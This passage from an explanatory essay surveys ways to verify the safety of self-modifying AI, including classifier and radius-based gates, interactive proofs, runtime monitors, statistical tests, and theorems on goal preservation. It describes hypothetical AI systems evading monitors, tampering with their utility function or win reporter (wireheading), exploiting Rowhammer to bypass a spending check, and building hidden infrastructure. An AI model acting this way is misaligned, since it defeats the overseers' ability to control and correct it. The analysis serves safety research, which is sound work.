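Proofs are expensive, so a company might prefer a classifier, a program trained to recognise unsafe changes from examples. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied how well such a gate could work over a long series of changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*-th change if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things:

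δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, and the second rules out a gate that is safe only because it accepts almost no changes. Scrivens describes the second sum as accepted improvement, but it counts every safe change, including useless ones. The first condition is weaker than the non-destruction property, because a finite risk can still be large.

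The main result is that a classifier's two error rates are linked by

TPR ≤ C·δ^β,

where β is less than 1 and C depends on how closely safe and unsafe changes resemble each other. To see why, suppose the gate looks at certain features of each change, and let ρ(x) be how many times more common the features x are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If ρ never exceeded 50, no gate could accept safe changes more than 50 times as often as unsafe ones, so TPR would be at most 50δ. In general ρ has no upper limit, but very high values may be rare. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, deals with this case. If A is the set of features the gate accepts and P⁻ is the distribution of features among unsafe changes, then for any α > 1

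TPR = ∫_A ρ dP⁻ ≤ (∫ ρ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α).

The second integral covers all possible features, so it doesn't depend on which ones the gate accepts. Its root is the constant C, and β is 1 − 1/α. A better classifier that uses the same features is still subject to the limit.

For example, suppose the features give each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, C ≈ 2.72 and β = ⅔. If the gate's risk falls as 1/n², then TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than 10, so the gate would accept fewer than ten safe changes on average, even if the AI kept proposing them for ever. The average total is also finite whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ with p > 1, provided that ρ is not too large too often.

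Scrivens points out an exception when δₙ shrinks as 1/(n (ln n)²). The total risk is still finite, but raising each term to the power β makes the sum infinite, so the inequality no longer limits the total number of accepted changes. With the bell curves above, the best possible classifier then meets both conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out every classifier, and the stronger argument against them is that they can accept few changes in practice.

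Scrivens calculates this for a million steps with a total risk budget of 1. The best approach is to spread the budget evenly, which allows a risk of one in a million at each step. In a normal distribution, a threshold that only one unsafe change in a million passes is 4.753 standard deviations above the unsafe average. The safe average is one standard deviation higher, so the threshold is 3.753 above it, and about 0.0000872 of safe changes pass. Over a million safe changes, that comes to

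1,000,000 × 0.0000872 ≈ 87.

If all million changes were safe, a verifier that accepted half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000. The classifier's budget is also loose. If all million changes were unsafe, the classifier would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

### Accepting only small changes

Scrivens's verifier starts from an AI already known to be safe and accepts only changes that stay close to it. Let θ₀ be the list of parameters of a robot's controller, and suppose the robot always stays at least a distance *m* from every obstacle. Let *L* be a number such that changing the parameters by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most L × d. The gate accepts new parameters θ if

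‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The path then moves by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. In one test, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the radius was about 0.0073. Checking the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

The theorem about classifiers doesn't apply to this gate, even though the gate also only accepts or rejects changes. The theorem assumes that any set of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. That assumption fails once the gate has access to the parameters, because no change inside the radius is unsafe. The gate's advantage comes from using m and L, and a classifier with the same information could do equally well.

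The gap between 87 and 500,000 also depends on the size of the changes. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens reports that with 240 parameters the verifier accepts about half of all random changes if each parameter typically moves by 0.00033. If each moves by 0.01, as in the tests of classifiers on the same robot, it accepts fewer than one in a million, so it would probably accept none over a million steps.

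An AI can move beyond the radius by going to its edge, running the full safety test there and drawing a new radius around that position. With a simulated robot arm, doing this ten times improved performance and increased the safety margin. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run. One of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. That run used an estimated value of L, and the gate is sound only if L is high enough.

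### What "safe" meant in the tests

The tests used three quite different definitions of safety, and none of them resembles the non-destruction property.

| System | Adjustable parameters | What counted as safe | How Scrivens obtained L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | 84 to 17,408 | The robot's centre never enters any of three circles on a fixed list of journeys | Calculated | Every sampled change within the radius was safe |
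| GPT-2, an early language model | 147,456 | Its perplexity stays below twice the starting value | Estimated | 50 of 50 sampled changes within the radius were safe |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model | 1,261,568 | It passes a test of ten hostile prompts | Estimated | It passed all 42 full safety tests |

For the robot, Scrivens regards the guarantee of no false acceptances as unconditional up to 17,408 parameters, because L is calculated mathematically rather than estimated. The calculated L is cautious, which makes the radius much smaller. For the largest robot controller, the calculated L was 6,533 and the estimated L was 8.5, so the radius was about 770 times smaller than the estimate would give.

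For GPT-2, Scrivens reports an acceptance rate of 0.352 and no false acceptances, provided the estimated L is high enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and GPT-2 started at 16.3 with a limit of 32.6. The margin of 16.31 and the estimated L of 0.168 would give a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Of 100 changes tested outside the cap, only eight were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimate of L was too low for the larger radius and only the cap excluded them. Fifty successes in fifty trials also can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

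The Qwen result depended heavily on the test. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts instead of ten, the model failed 20 of 49 full safety tests and ended up unsafe by the stricter standard. The radius check accepted about three-quarters of the training steps, much as before.

An AI that planned to turn the Earth into paperclips could pass the GPT-2 test, as long as it still predicted text well. Ruling out such an AI with this method would require measuring how far its present behaviour is from destroying the world, and how much a small change in its parameters could reduce that distance. Both can be worked out with geometry for a robot moving among circles. But if an AI signs contracts, a tiny change might turn a "no" into a "yes" in one important email, so L could be enormous and the permitted radius close to zero. The method also covers only changes to a fixed list of numbers,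 so it could not measure the distance to a new program the AI wrote or a successor it built with a different design.

### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Some proofs may be too long for even a fast checker to read. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier instead asks a stronger prover a series of random questions, and does not have to trust the prover. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, suggests that people could question the first advanced AI this way, and that each AI could then question its more powerful successor.

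Suppose a prover claims that two wallets have different colours, but the verifier is colour-blind and they look the same to her. She holds one in each hand, and the prover names the colours. She then puts her hands behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the wallets, and asks the prover to name the colours again. If they really differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are identical, the prover has to guess and has a 50% chance of being right. The chance of a false claim surviving *k* rounds is therefore

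2⁻ᵏ,

or about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty. A hundred rounds reduce it to less than one in 10³⁰. The verifier never learns to see colour, but she must keep the coin tosses secret, because a prover who could predict them would always pass.

Carlson cautions that an error rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ describes how often the test would approve a false claim, not how likely a particular behaviour is to be unsafe. People can therefore rely on the test if they use it on far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ behaviours.

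A gate of this kind could meet both of Scrivens's conditions. If the verifier asks at least 20 + 2 log₂ n questions about the *n*-th change, the risk is at most 2⁻²⁰/n², and the total risk over infinitely many changes is less than two in a million. A truthful prover passes every round, so the extra questions slow the process but don't cause the gate to reject any true claims.

The difficulty is finding a suitable set of questions. Carlson describes one for checking that an AI hasn't altered a protected part of its control system. The verifier converts the original and current versions into polynomials and compares their values at random points. If the two versions behave differently, the values agree at most a third of the time, so after 20 rounds the chance of missing the difference is less than one in three billion. An AI could then rewrite the purchasing program's check to run faster,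 provided the new check makes the same decisions. But the method works only for programs that read each input at most once on any path.

In Carlson's scheme, each rule in the AI's control system gets a prime number, and each behaviour gets the product of the primes for the rules that led to it. In one example, a robot reaches the question "Is task ethical?" by a route with the product 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558, where 31 stands for that question. A verifier can divide the product by 31 to confirm that the robot asked the question, but this doesn't show whether the robot answered it correctly.

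Carlson accepts that nobody can yet state ethical rules precisely enough for this scheme. Without a precise definition of safety, questioning an AI might make unethical behaviour less likely but would not prove the AI safe. The colour-blind verifier could test the prover because she knew that if the colours were different, the prover would notice every swap. Nobody has found a comparable test for the claim that an AI will never become a destructive resource maximiser.

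## The view that proof is the wrong standard

A proof of the non-destruction property covers a mathematical model of an AI and its surroundings, and that model may not match the real world, where a paperclip maximiser would take apart farms and power stations. Some critics therefore think that a company with such a proof shouldn't treat it as a guarantee. Several of them would rather estimate how likely the AI is to cause a disaster, watch it closely and keep reducing the risk.

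### Four gaps between a proof and the world

A proof can mislead a company if the specification omits something, the model of the surroundings is wrong, the hardware doesn't behave as modelled, or the proof contains an error.

The security proof for Rabin's encryption system left out one kind of attack. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender divides m² by *n* and keeps the remainder. Decrypting it means finding a square root in this arithmetic, and Rabin proved that this is as hard as factoring *n* for anyone without the key. But MIRI notes that the cryptographer Ron Rivest soon found that an attacker can break the system much more easily by tricking the key's owner into decrypting a message the attacker has chosen.

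Suppose n = 77. The attacker picks 10, finds that 10² leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. This number has four square roots modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the owner might reply with 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can read every message. Rabin's theorem was true, but its definition of an attack didn't include getting help from the owner. Similarly, a specification might limit what an AI buys but not what it persuades other people to buy.

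The formal verification of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, shows how much a proof can depend on its model of the surroundings. In the model, each aircraft responds correctly to instructions and has no mechanical fault, so the theorem does not apply to a flight whose pilot turns the wrong way. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a correct model can be very hard to prove anything about, so people have to design models partly to suit the prover. That makes it tempting to leave out faults and human error.

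Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Dalrymple and colleagues' separate world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

Hardware can undermine a proof even when the program's code is correct. Security proofs usually ignore a computer's power consumption and the electromagnetic radiation it gives off, and attackers have sometimes used these to break encryption. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program rapidly rewrites the memory cells on either side of another cell, which can change the middle cell's contents even though the program never writes to it.

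Suppose the purchasing program's counter is at 90, which is 1011010 in binary. If the planner repeatedly accesses the neighbouring memory cells until the first 1 becomes a 0, the counter reads 26. The check then approves another 74 units, bringing the total to 164, even though every line of the proof is still valid.

Computer arithmetic can cause similar trouble. Hatfield-Dodds warns that conclusions about a neural network are irrelevant if they come from treating the computer's floating-point numbers as real numbers. One common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. If the purchasing program used this format and had a limit of 20 million, its counter would stick at 16,777,216 and the program could keep buying single units for ever.

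Errors in the proof itself, like the one in the "provably secure" signature scheme of 2007, are probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. A mechanical checker can check the proof, and the checker is much smaller, and so easier to examine, than an AI or a model of the world.

### What MIRI asked for, then and now

Luke Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI in 2013 that its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" AI, despite the institute's reputation for demanding one. Nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof has no errors, so no AI can be provably friendly in the strongest sense. According to MIRI, proofs offer more precision than any other method, and they complement testing. They might cover only the top layer of an AI's control system. Muehlhauser also thought that Yudkowsky, when he spoke of proof, probably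 meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online companion has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which answers "No." The page says a proof that a superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle", and gives Rowhammer as an example of why. It adds that such a proof probably wouldn't be worth it even if it were possible, because society should take justified risks. It argues that people should stop because the danger from superintelligence is extreme, like that of a car heading for a cliff.

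The main change is that the companion doesn't ask for a proof, whereas in 2013 MIRI thought that an AI with a correctness proof might work and that one without it "definitely won't work". But both texts say that a theorem cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world, and neither predicts that an AI will turn out friendly by luck. They also discuss different kinds of proof. The companion rejects a literal proof that an AI will be good, which MIRI had already said nobody could have with certainty, and it doesn't discuss more limited proofs about an AI's internal structure.

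The argument from physical uncertainty is correct, but it doesn't favour testing over proof. A test also relies on assumptions about the world, such as that the AI will behave in use as it did in the laboratory.

### The dispute over provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require proofs for chips, drones and DNA synthesisers drew detailed criticism online in 2024, and Omohundro answered much of it.

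The main critic argued that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to machines in the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code would run correctly. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk on a Mars mission. Omohundro replied that bridge engineers already have precise equations, tables of material properties and a good idea of when these apply. He argued that a prover could confirm that a design follows all their rules, and that anyone could check the result.

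Another participant answered that it would be easy to design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses, because the rules are written for designers who want their bridges to stand. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said that proofs should cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. That seems achievable for a lock or a memory chip, but specifying the class for a superintelligence would require knowing what it could do.

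The critic's next objection was that the worst threats are too complicated to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro answered that a DNA synthesiser doesn't have to predict harm. It could reject any sequence without a digital signature from an organisation that had judged it safe. This is a good answer because checking a signature is simple and exact. But the proof would establish only that the machine rejects unsigned sequences, and people would still have to decide which sequences to sign.

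Even a perfect model needs data about its starting state, and the critic noted that mapping a millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. Omohundro, responding to a similar worry about prediction, pointed out that a proof may need far less than a simulation does. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*. If *v* is its speed and *x* its distance from the resting point, its energy

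E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from the resting point, and nobody has to calculate its path. The person Omohundro was answering doubted that anything so neat exists for a complex mind built from neural networks. Omohundro accepted that such minds are hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still put constraints on them and prove that they stay within those constraints.

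They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proof went well beyond that. But the critic had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs. Better theorem proving doesn't settle the critic's doubt that AI would transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived, by which point it would be too late.

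Finally, the critic asked how a buyer could know that a physical machine, or a chatbot reached over a network, is the one described in the proof. Omohundro suggested hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when tampered with, and trustworthy records of each component's origin. These measures could expose later tampering, but somebody would still have to make sure that the factory built the hardware correctly. Omohundro also saw Rowhammer as a reason for more proof. Engineers could model the electrical effect and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never trigger it. That would work for effects that engineers know about.

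A commenter raised a problem that bears more directly on non-destruction. Proving that a program resists attack is difficult but feasible, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. Proving that the program is no threat to anything else is far harder. The commenter's example was a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an internet database and happens to trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break, and the proof would have to show that the program causes none of these failures, even indirectly. Forbidding the program to affect anything would avoid this difficulty but make the program useless. An over-cautious limit, such as an energy cap, lies between these extremes.

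Omohundro said the aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, not to prove that a general AI behaves well. The same critics found this aim much more plausible. But one of them pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space, and Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs could be a huge problem. A destructive resource maximiser needs only matter and energy, and most of the world's supply has no verified hardware guarding it.

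### Estimating and limiting the risk

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects advanced AI to learn models of the world that people can't understand. Designers can specify that a self-driving car must wait for a cyclist before turning right, but they could not write comparable safeguards for an AI that had learned how billions of people influence one another. Hibbard therefore proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that the AI is ethical.

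A probabilistic guarantee depends on an estimate of how likely each modification is to fail. Suppose developers test *m* modifications of the same kind and none fails. If each had a chance *p* of failing, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ᵐ, so they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/m. Keeping the risk over 1,000 modifications below 1% requires a *p* of about one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to establish. The developers would also have to assume that later modifications resemble the ones they tested, and they could hardly run realistic tests if a failure would destroy the world.

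Spears came to favour monitoring an AI while it runs, which limits the damage without anyone having to predict how often the AI will misbehave. Suppose a factory run by an AI is allowed 10,000 megajoules a day and can draw at most 50 megajoules a second. If switching it off takes ten seconds, it can use another 500 megajoules after the alarm, so the alarm must sound at 9,500. The limit then holds through any number of self-modifications, as long as the meter and the switch work and the AI has no other source of power.

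A monitor that sometimes misses a dangerous change can still help a great deal. If each modification has a probability *p* of being catastrophic, and the monitor misses a fraction *q* of catastrophic changes, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over *n* modifications rises from (1 − p)ⁿ to (1 − pq)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand and *q* at one in a hundred, that chance is about 90% over 10,000 modifications, compared with less than one in 20,000 without the monitor. This assumes that *q* stays the same, which is doubtful if the AI is learning how the monitor works.

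In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that any fixed safeguard would hold for an AI at or above human level. An AI with some unchangeable parts will often find ways to work around them, or it could ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change them. Having one AI guard another helps only if the guard has suitable motives. These objections apply equally to proof-checking gates and monitors.

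Goertzel would instead give the AI "metagoals", which are goals about how to manage its own goals. Some of them rely on a theorem about contractions. If every update reduces the distance between any two possible states to at most *c* times what it was, where *c* is less than 1, repeated updates lead to a single fixed point, and the distance from it after *n* updates is at most cⁿ times the original distance. With *c* at 0.9, at most about half a per cent of the distance remains after 50 updates. Goertzel applies this to probabilities of behaviour, assumes that updates are contractions on average, and only sketches the proofs. The method is meant to produce a strong tendency towards stable goals, but it doesn't give an error rate or show that the fixed point is harmless. Because a contraction leads to the same fixed point from any starting point, an AI with good initial goals could still end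 up maximising paperclips if its update rule led there.

### Statistical tests for self-modifications

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The test compares the proposed version with the current one on fresh examples and accepts the new version only if there is strong enough evidence that its average score is higher.

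If every test had the same chance of error, an AI that kept proposing useless changes would eventually get one accepted by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total risk δ and allow the *k*-th test an error probability of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These amounts add up to δ over infinitely many tests, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms except the first cancel. So the chance of ever accepting a change that does not improve the score is at most δ, however many changes the AI proposes. In the experiments, δ was 5%.

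Later tests need more evidence. If μ is the true improvement and β is the chance of missing it, one suitable test needs slightly more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

examples. The table shows what this means for an improvement of one percentage point that the gate should detect 90% of the time, with δ at 5%.

| Test number | Permitted chance of error | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 236,000 |
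| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 368,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | 631,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 trillion | 994,000 |

The effort required grows slowly, but the evidence does have to get stronger. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each test can be, the gate will accept only finitely many changes on average. Scrivens found a similar limit for classifiers.

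In a simulation with 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, a quick screening test accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate accepted no such changes, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% chance of error on every test also accepted none and used slightly fewer evaluations than the statistical gate, so this experiment doesn't show a benefit from dividing the allowed risk of error among the tests.

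Wu and colleagues also tried their gate on an image classifier, using 25,000 random draws from a pool of images for each test. In the first test, the new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the change. The second proposal had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it alone was right on 401 draws and the existing version alone on 405, so the gate kept the existing version.

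All this concerns improvement in a chosen score, and Wu and colleagues say their guarantee puts no limit on catastrophic losses. Suppose a change raises a factory AI's average score by two points but adds a one-in-a-million chance that the AI seizes the power grid. If the score barely reflects that risk, accepting the change would be correct by the gate's standard.

If the gate scores safety instead of performance, an AI that never breaks the rules can't improve its score, so the gate would have to accept versions that are at most slightly worse than the current one. These losses can accumulate. If each change is allowed to raise the daily chance of a violation by one in 10,000, a thousand changes could raise it by ten percentage points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software in which this kind of decline is called "bio-creep".

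The guarantee also requires the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much risk the gate has used to be protected. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) points out that self-evolving agents normally help to produce the data and evaluator used to judge them. Sengupta's system keeps the underlying model fixed and lets the agent change only a small adapter and the surrounding software, with a fixed error budget for all the changes. On 52 programming tasks, the system's full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But such a gate can only select among behaviours that the fixed model already produces.

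An agent with more freedom can change the source of its later proposals. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that each update changes the agent that will generate the next modification. Wu and colleagues' error budget still applies in this case, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its proposals. It doesn't cover a proposal to rewrite the gate, which would need a separate argument.

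## Whether a goal survives self-modification

If an AI starts without a destructive goal, its successors will also lack one as long as every change preserves the goal. The usual reason to expect changes to preserve it is that an agent judges each change by the goal it has now. A medical AI would therefore refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, and for the same reason a paperclip maximiser would not adopt a kinder goal.

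Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this argument to advanced AI systems of any design and argued that nearly all of them will protect their utility functions from change unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. But according to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a critique by Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards keeping them but not guaranteed to. A proof of the non-destruction property needs a guarantee, and several researchers have tried to find out exactly when there is one.

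### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made the habit of judging changes by the present goal into a formal rule. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. The search continues until it finds a rewrite together with a proof that

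u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program).

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching for a better one. Suppose u counts paperclips, and the machine has 100 hours left and makes 10 paperclips an hour. A candidate rewrite takes an hour to install, raises output to 12 an hour and deletes the proof searcher. It would yield 99 × 12 = 1,188 paperclips, compared with 1,000 if the machine never changed. But if the axioms imply that ten more hours of searching will produce a rewrite that makes 20 an hour, waiting would yield 10 × 10 + 90 × 20 = 1,900. In that case, the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting unless its axioms are inconsistent.

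Schmidhuber uses this comparison to answer the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. The machine accepts the first rewrite only if that rewrite is worth more, counting all the later rewrites it leads to. The machine can even replace u, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old u.

However, "destructive" here means bad according to u, and the theorem holds for any utility function that can be written formally. The machine therefore protects a paperclip goal as firmly as a good one. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it should spend ten years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. A machine that values only paperclips could dismantle buildings people need, such as a hospital, to get those resources.

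A proof that a rewrite is useful does not show that it is harmless. To ensure that the machine never becomes destructive, a company would have to require a second proof, of harmlessness, for each rewrite or choose a utility function u under which destruction could never be worthwhile. The machine also relies on its own proofs about later proof searchers, which raises a separate problem involving Löb's theorem.

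### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues looked for cases in which the informal argument fails. In their models, the agent chooses at every step both how to act and what its next version will be like. In the first model, it chooses its next policy, the rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. In the second, it chooses its next utility function, and the next version maximises that function as well as it can.

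A utility function here gives each step a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If hₖ is the history up to step k, an agent at step t could value a plan in any of three ways:

- A hedonistic agent expects Σ γ^(k − t) uₖ₊₁(hₖ). It scores each step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent expects Σ γ^(k − t) uₜ(hₖ). It uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, even if it is about to replace that policy.
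- A realistic agent also expects Σ γ^(k − t) uₜ(hₖ), but it predicts later actions from the policies it will actually have.

Suppose a factory AI scores 0.8 for each day it fills its orders, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Filling orders forever is worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8. The AI discovers that it can give itself a utility function that scores 1 whatever happens. Assume the new version would stop filling orders from the next day, because working can't raise its score.

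| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best choice in every situation is the utility function that always scores 1, because this reaches the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ). Their example is a chess-playing AI that is supposed to type its moves into a text interface, but a bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function instead. Once it has done so, it has no reason to win at chess. At worst, its only aim is to survive so that it keeps receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop.

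The ignorant agent has no preference about which successor it installs, because it doesn't expect the successor to act differently, so it could turn itself into a paperclip maximiser by accident.

Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro expected. If its first policy is optimal under its first utility function, u₁, every later policy it adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under u₁. The proof is an induction, like the one for the purchasing program. Suppose the present version acts optimally and considers a successor that would act worse after some possible event. The agent gives every possible event a probability above zero, so it expects less value from installing the successor than from keeping the original policy, and doesn't install it. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including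 those that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem guarantees that each successor's actions are as good as the original's according to u₁, but a successor may choose differently among actions that tie. If u₁ counts only filled orders, and the factory could fill them equally well with or without demolishing the village next door, a successor might demolish it. The theorem therefore rules out destruction only if every destructive action is strictly worse by u₁ than some alternative.

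The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best action, and knows exactly how each possible modification would change it.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes modifications, and the outside world doesn't react to them.
- Nobody else modifies the agent.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A successor might behave terribly in a situation that its predecessors' plans would never lead to, and a hardware fault could put it in that situation. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess AI leaving its utility function alone and tampering with the program that reports who won.

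Behaviour can also change while the goal stays the same. The medical AI might leave the village's electricity alone until a later, more capable version finds a way to take it.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real AI always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but allowed the agent to be imperfect in four ways. It could choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily. They then worked out how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, discounting that value to step t rather than to the start.

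The first imperfection is the most worrying. Suppose that at the start the agent's choice is worth at most ε less than the best possible one. By step t, its successors could be losing as much as

min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ)).

To see why, suppose the version at step t loses δ. The original agent discounts that loss to γ^(t − 1) × δ, and this must be no more than ε. The further away the loss is, the larger δ can be while still looking negligible from the start. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent could possibly gain or lose is 100, and the limit on the loss grows like this:

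| Step | Largest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 801 | 31 |
| 918 | 100 |

By step 918, the successors may be achieving nothing that counts toward the original goal. Heavier discounting speeds this up, and with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it could happen by step 67.

The figures are averages over all possible outcomes, and a rare outcome can be much worse. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent could install a successor that works perfectly unless an event with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs at the first step, in which case it does as badly as possible for ever. That successor would lose 99 in the rare case but only 0.0099 on average, which is less than ε, so a nearly perfect agent might accept it. If doing "as badly as possible" includes stripping the Earth, the non-destruction property has failed.

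Tětek and colleagues show that self-modification does not worsen the effects of the other three imperfections. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge will choose successors that are optimal by its own standards, so its errors don't grow. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most ε at every step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers.

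A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by at most ε, the limit is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which comes to 18 when ε is 0.001 and 99.5 when it is 0.01. Excessive discounting can be just as costly. An agent with γ = 0.99 slightly prefers 69 days of full production followed by none to 69 days of none followed by full production for ever. If the correct discount factor is 0.999, the first plan is worth about 67 and the second about 933.

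These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. Their model strictly limits the size of each error, though large but rare errors might be more realistic, and it leaves out any human who might notice the decline and correct it. But a proof has to cover the worst case. The decline would also matter to people, even though the discounted sum gives late steps almost no weight. Designers often discount because planning far ahead is hard, not because they care less about the future, and people alive at step 918 won't regard their own lives as nearly worthless.

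The formula also suggests that a gate would need to check that every version's choices are within ε of the best possible, judged from that version's own time. No version could then lose more than ε. The agent's own standard doesn't require this, because the agent judges every successor from the first step.

### When a satisficer becomes a maximiser

Since maximising causes much of the trouble, a designer might prefer a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that self-modification makes satisficers much less safe than they sound.

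Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected value of at least 10. Staying as it is yields 10, and rewriting itself as a maximiser yields 1,000,000. Both options meet its threshold, so its choice depends on how it happens to break ties. Armstrong argues more generally that a maximiser of a utility function U always produces at least as much expected U as a satisficer would in its place, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. A satisficer can therefore reach any target it could otherwise have reached by becoming a maximiser. This may also be the easiest way, if editing its own code is simpler than working out a complicated plan.

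Readers asked why an agent that already meets its target would bother to change. Armstrong replied that an agent content to stay as it is might never do anything at all, and that changing would satisfy the rule equally well. Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which the agent has to change. A satisficer that needs an expected 9 paperclips goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it refuses the 9. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects

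½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

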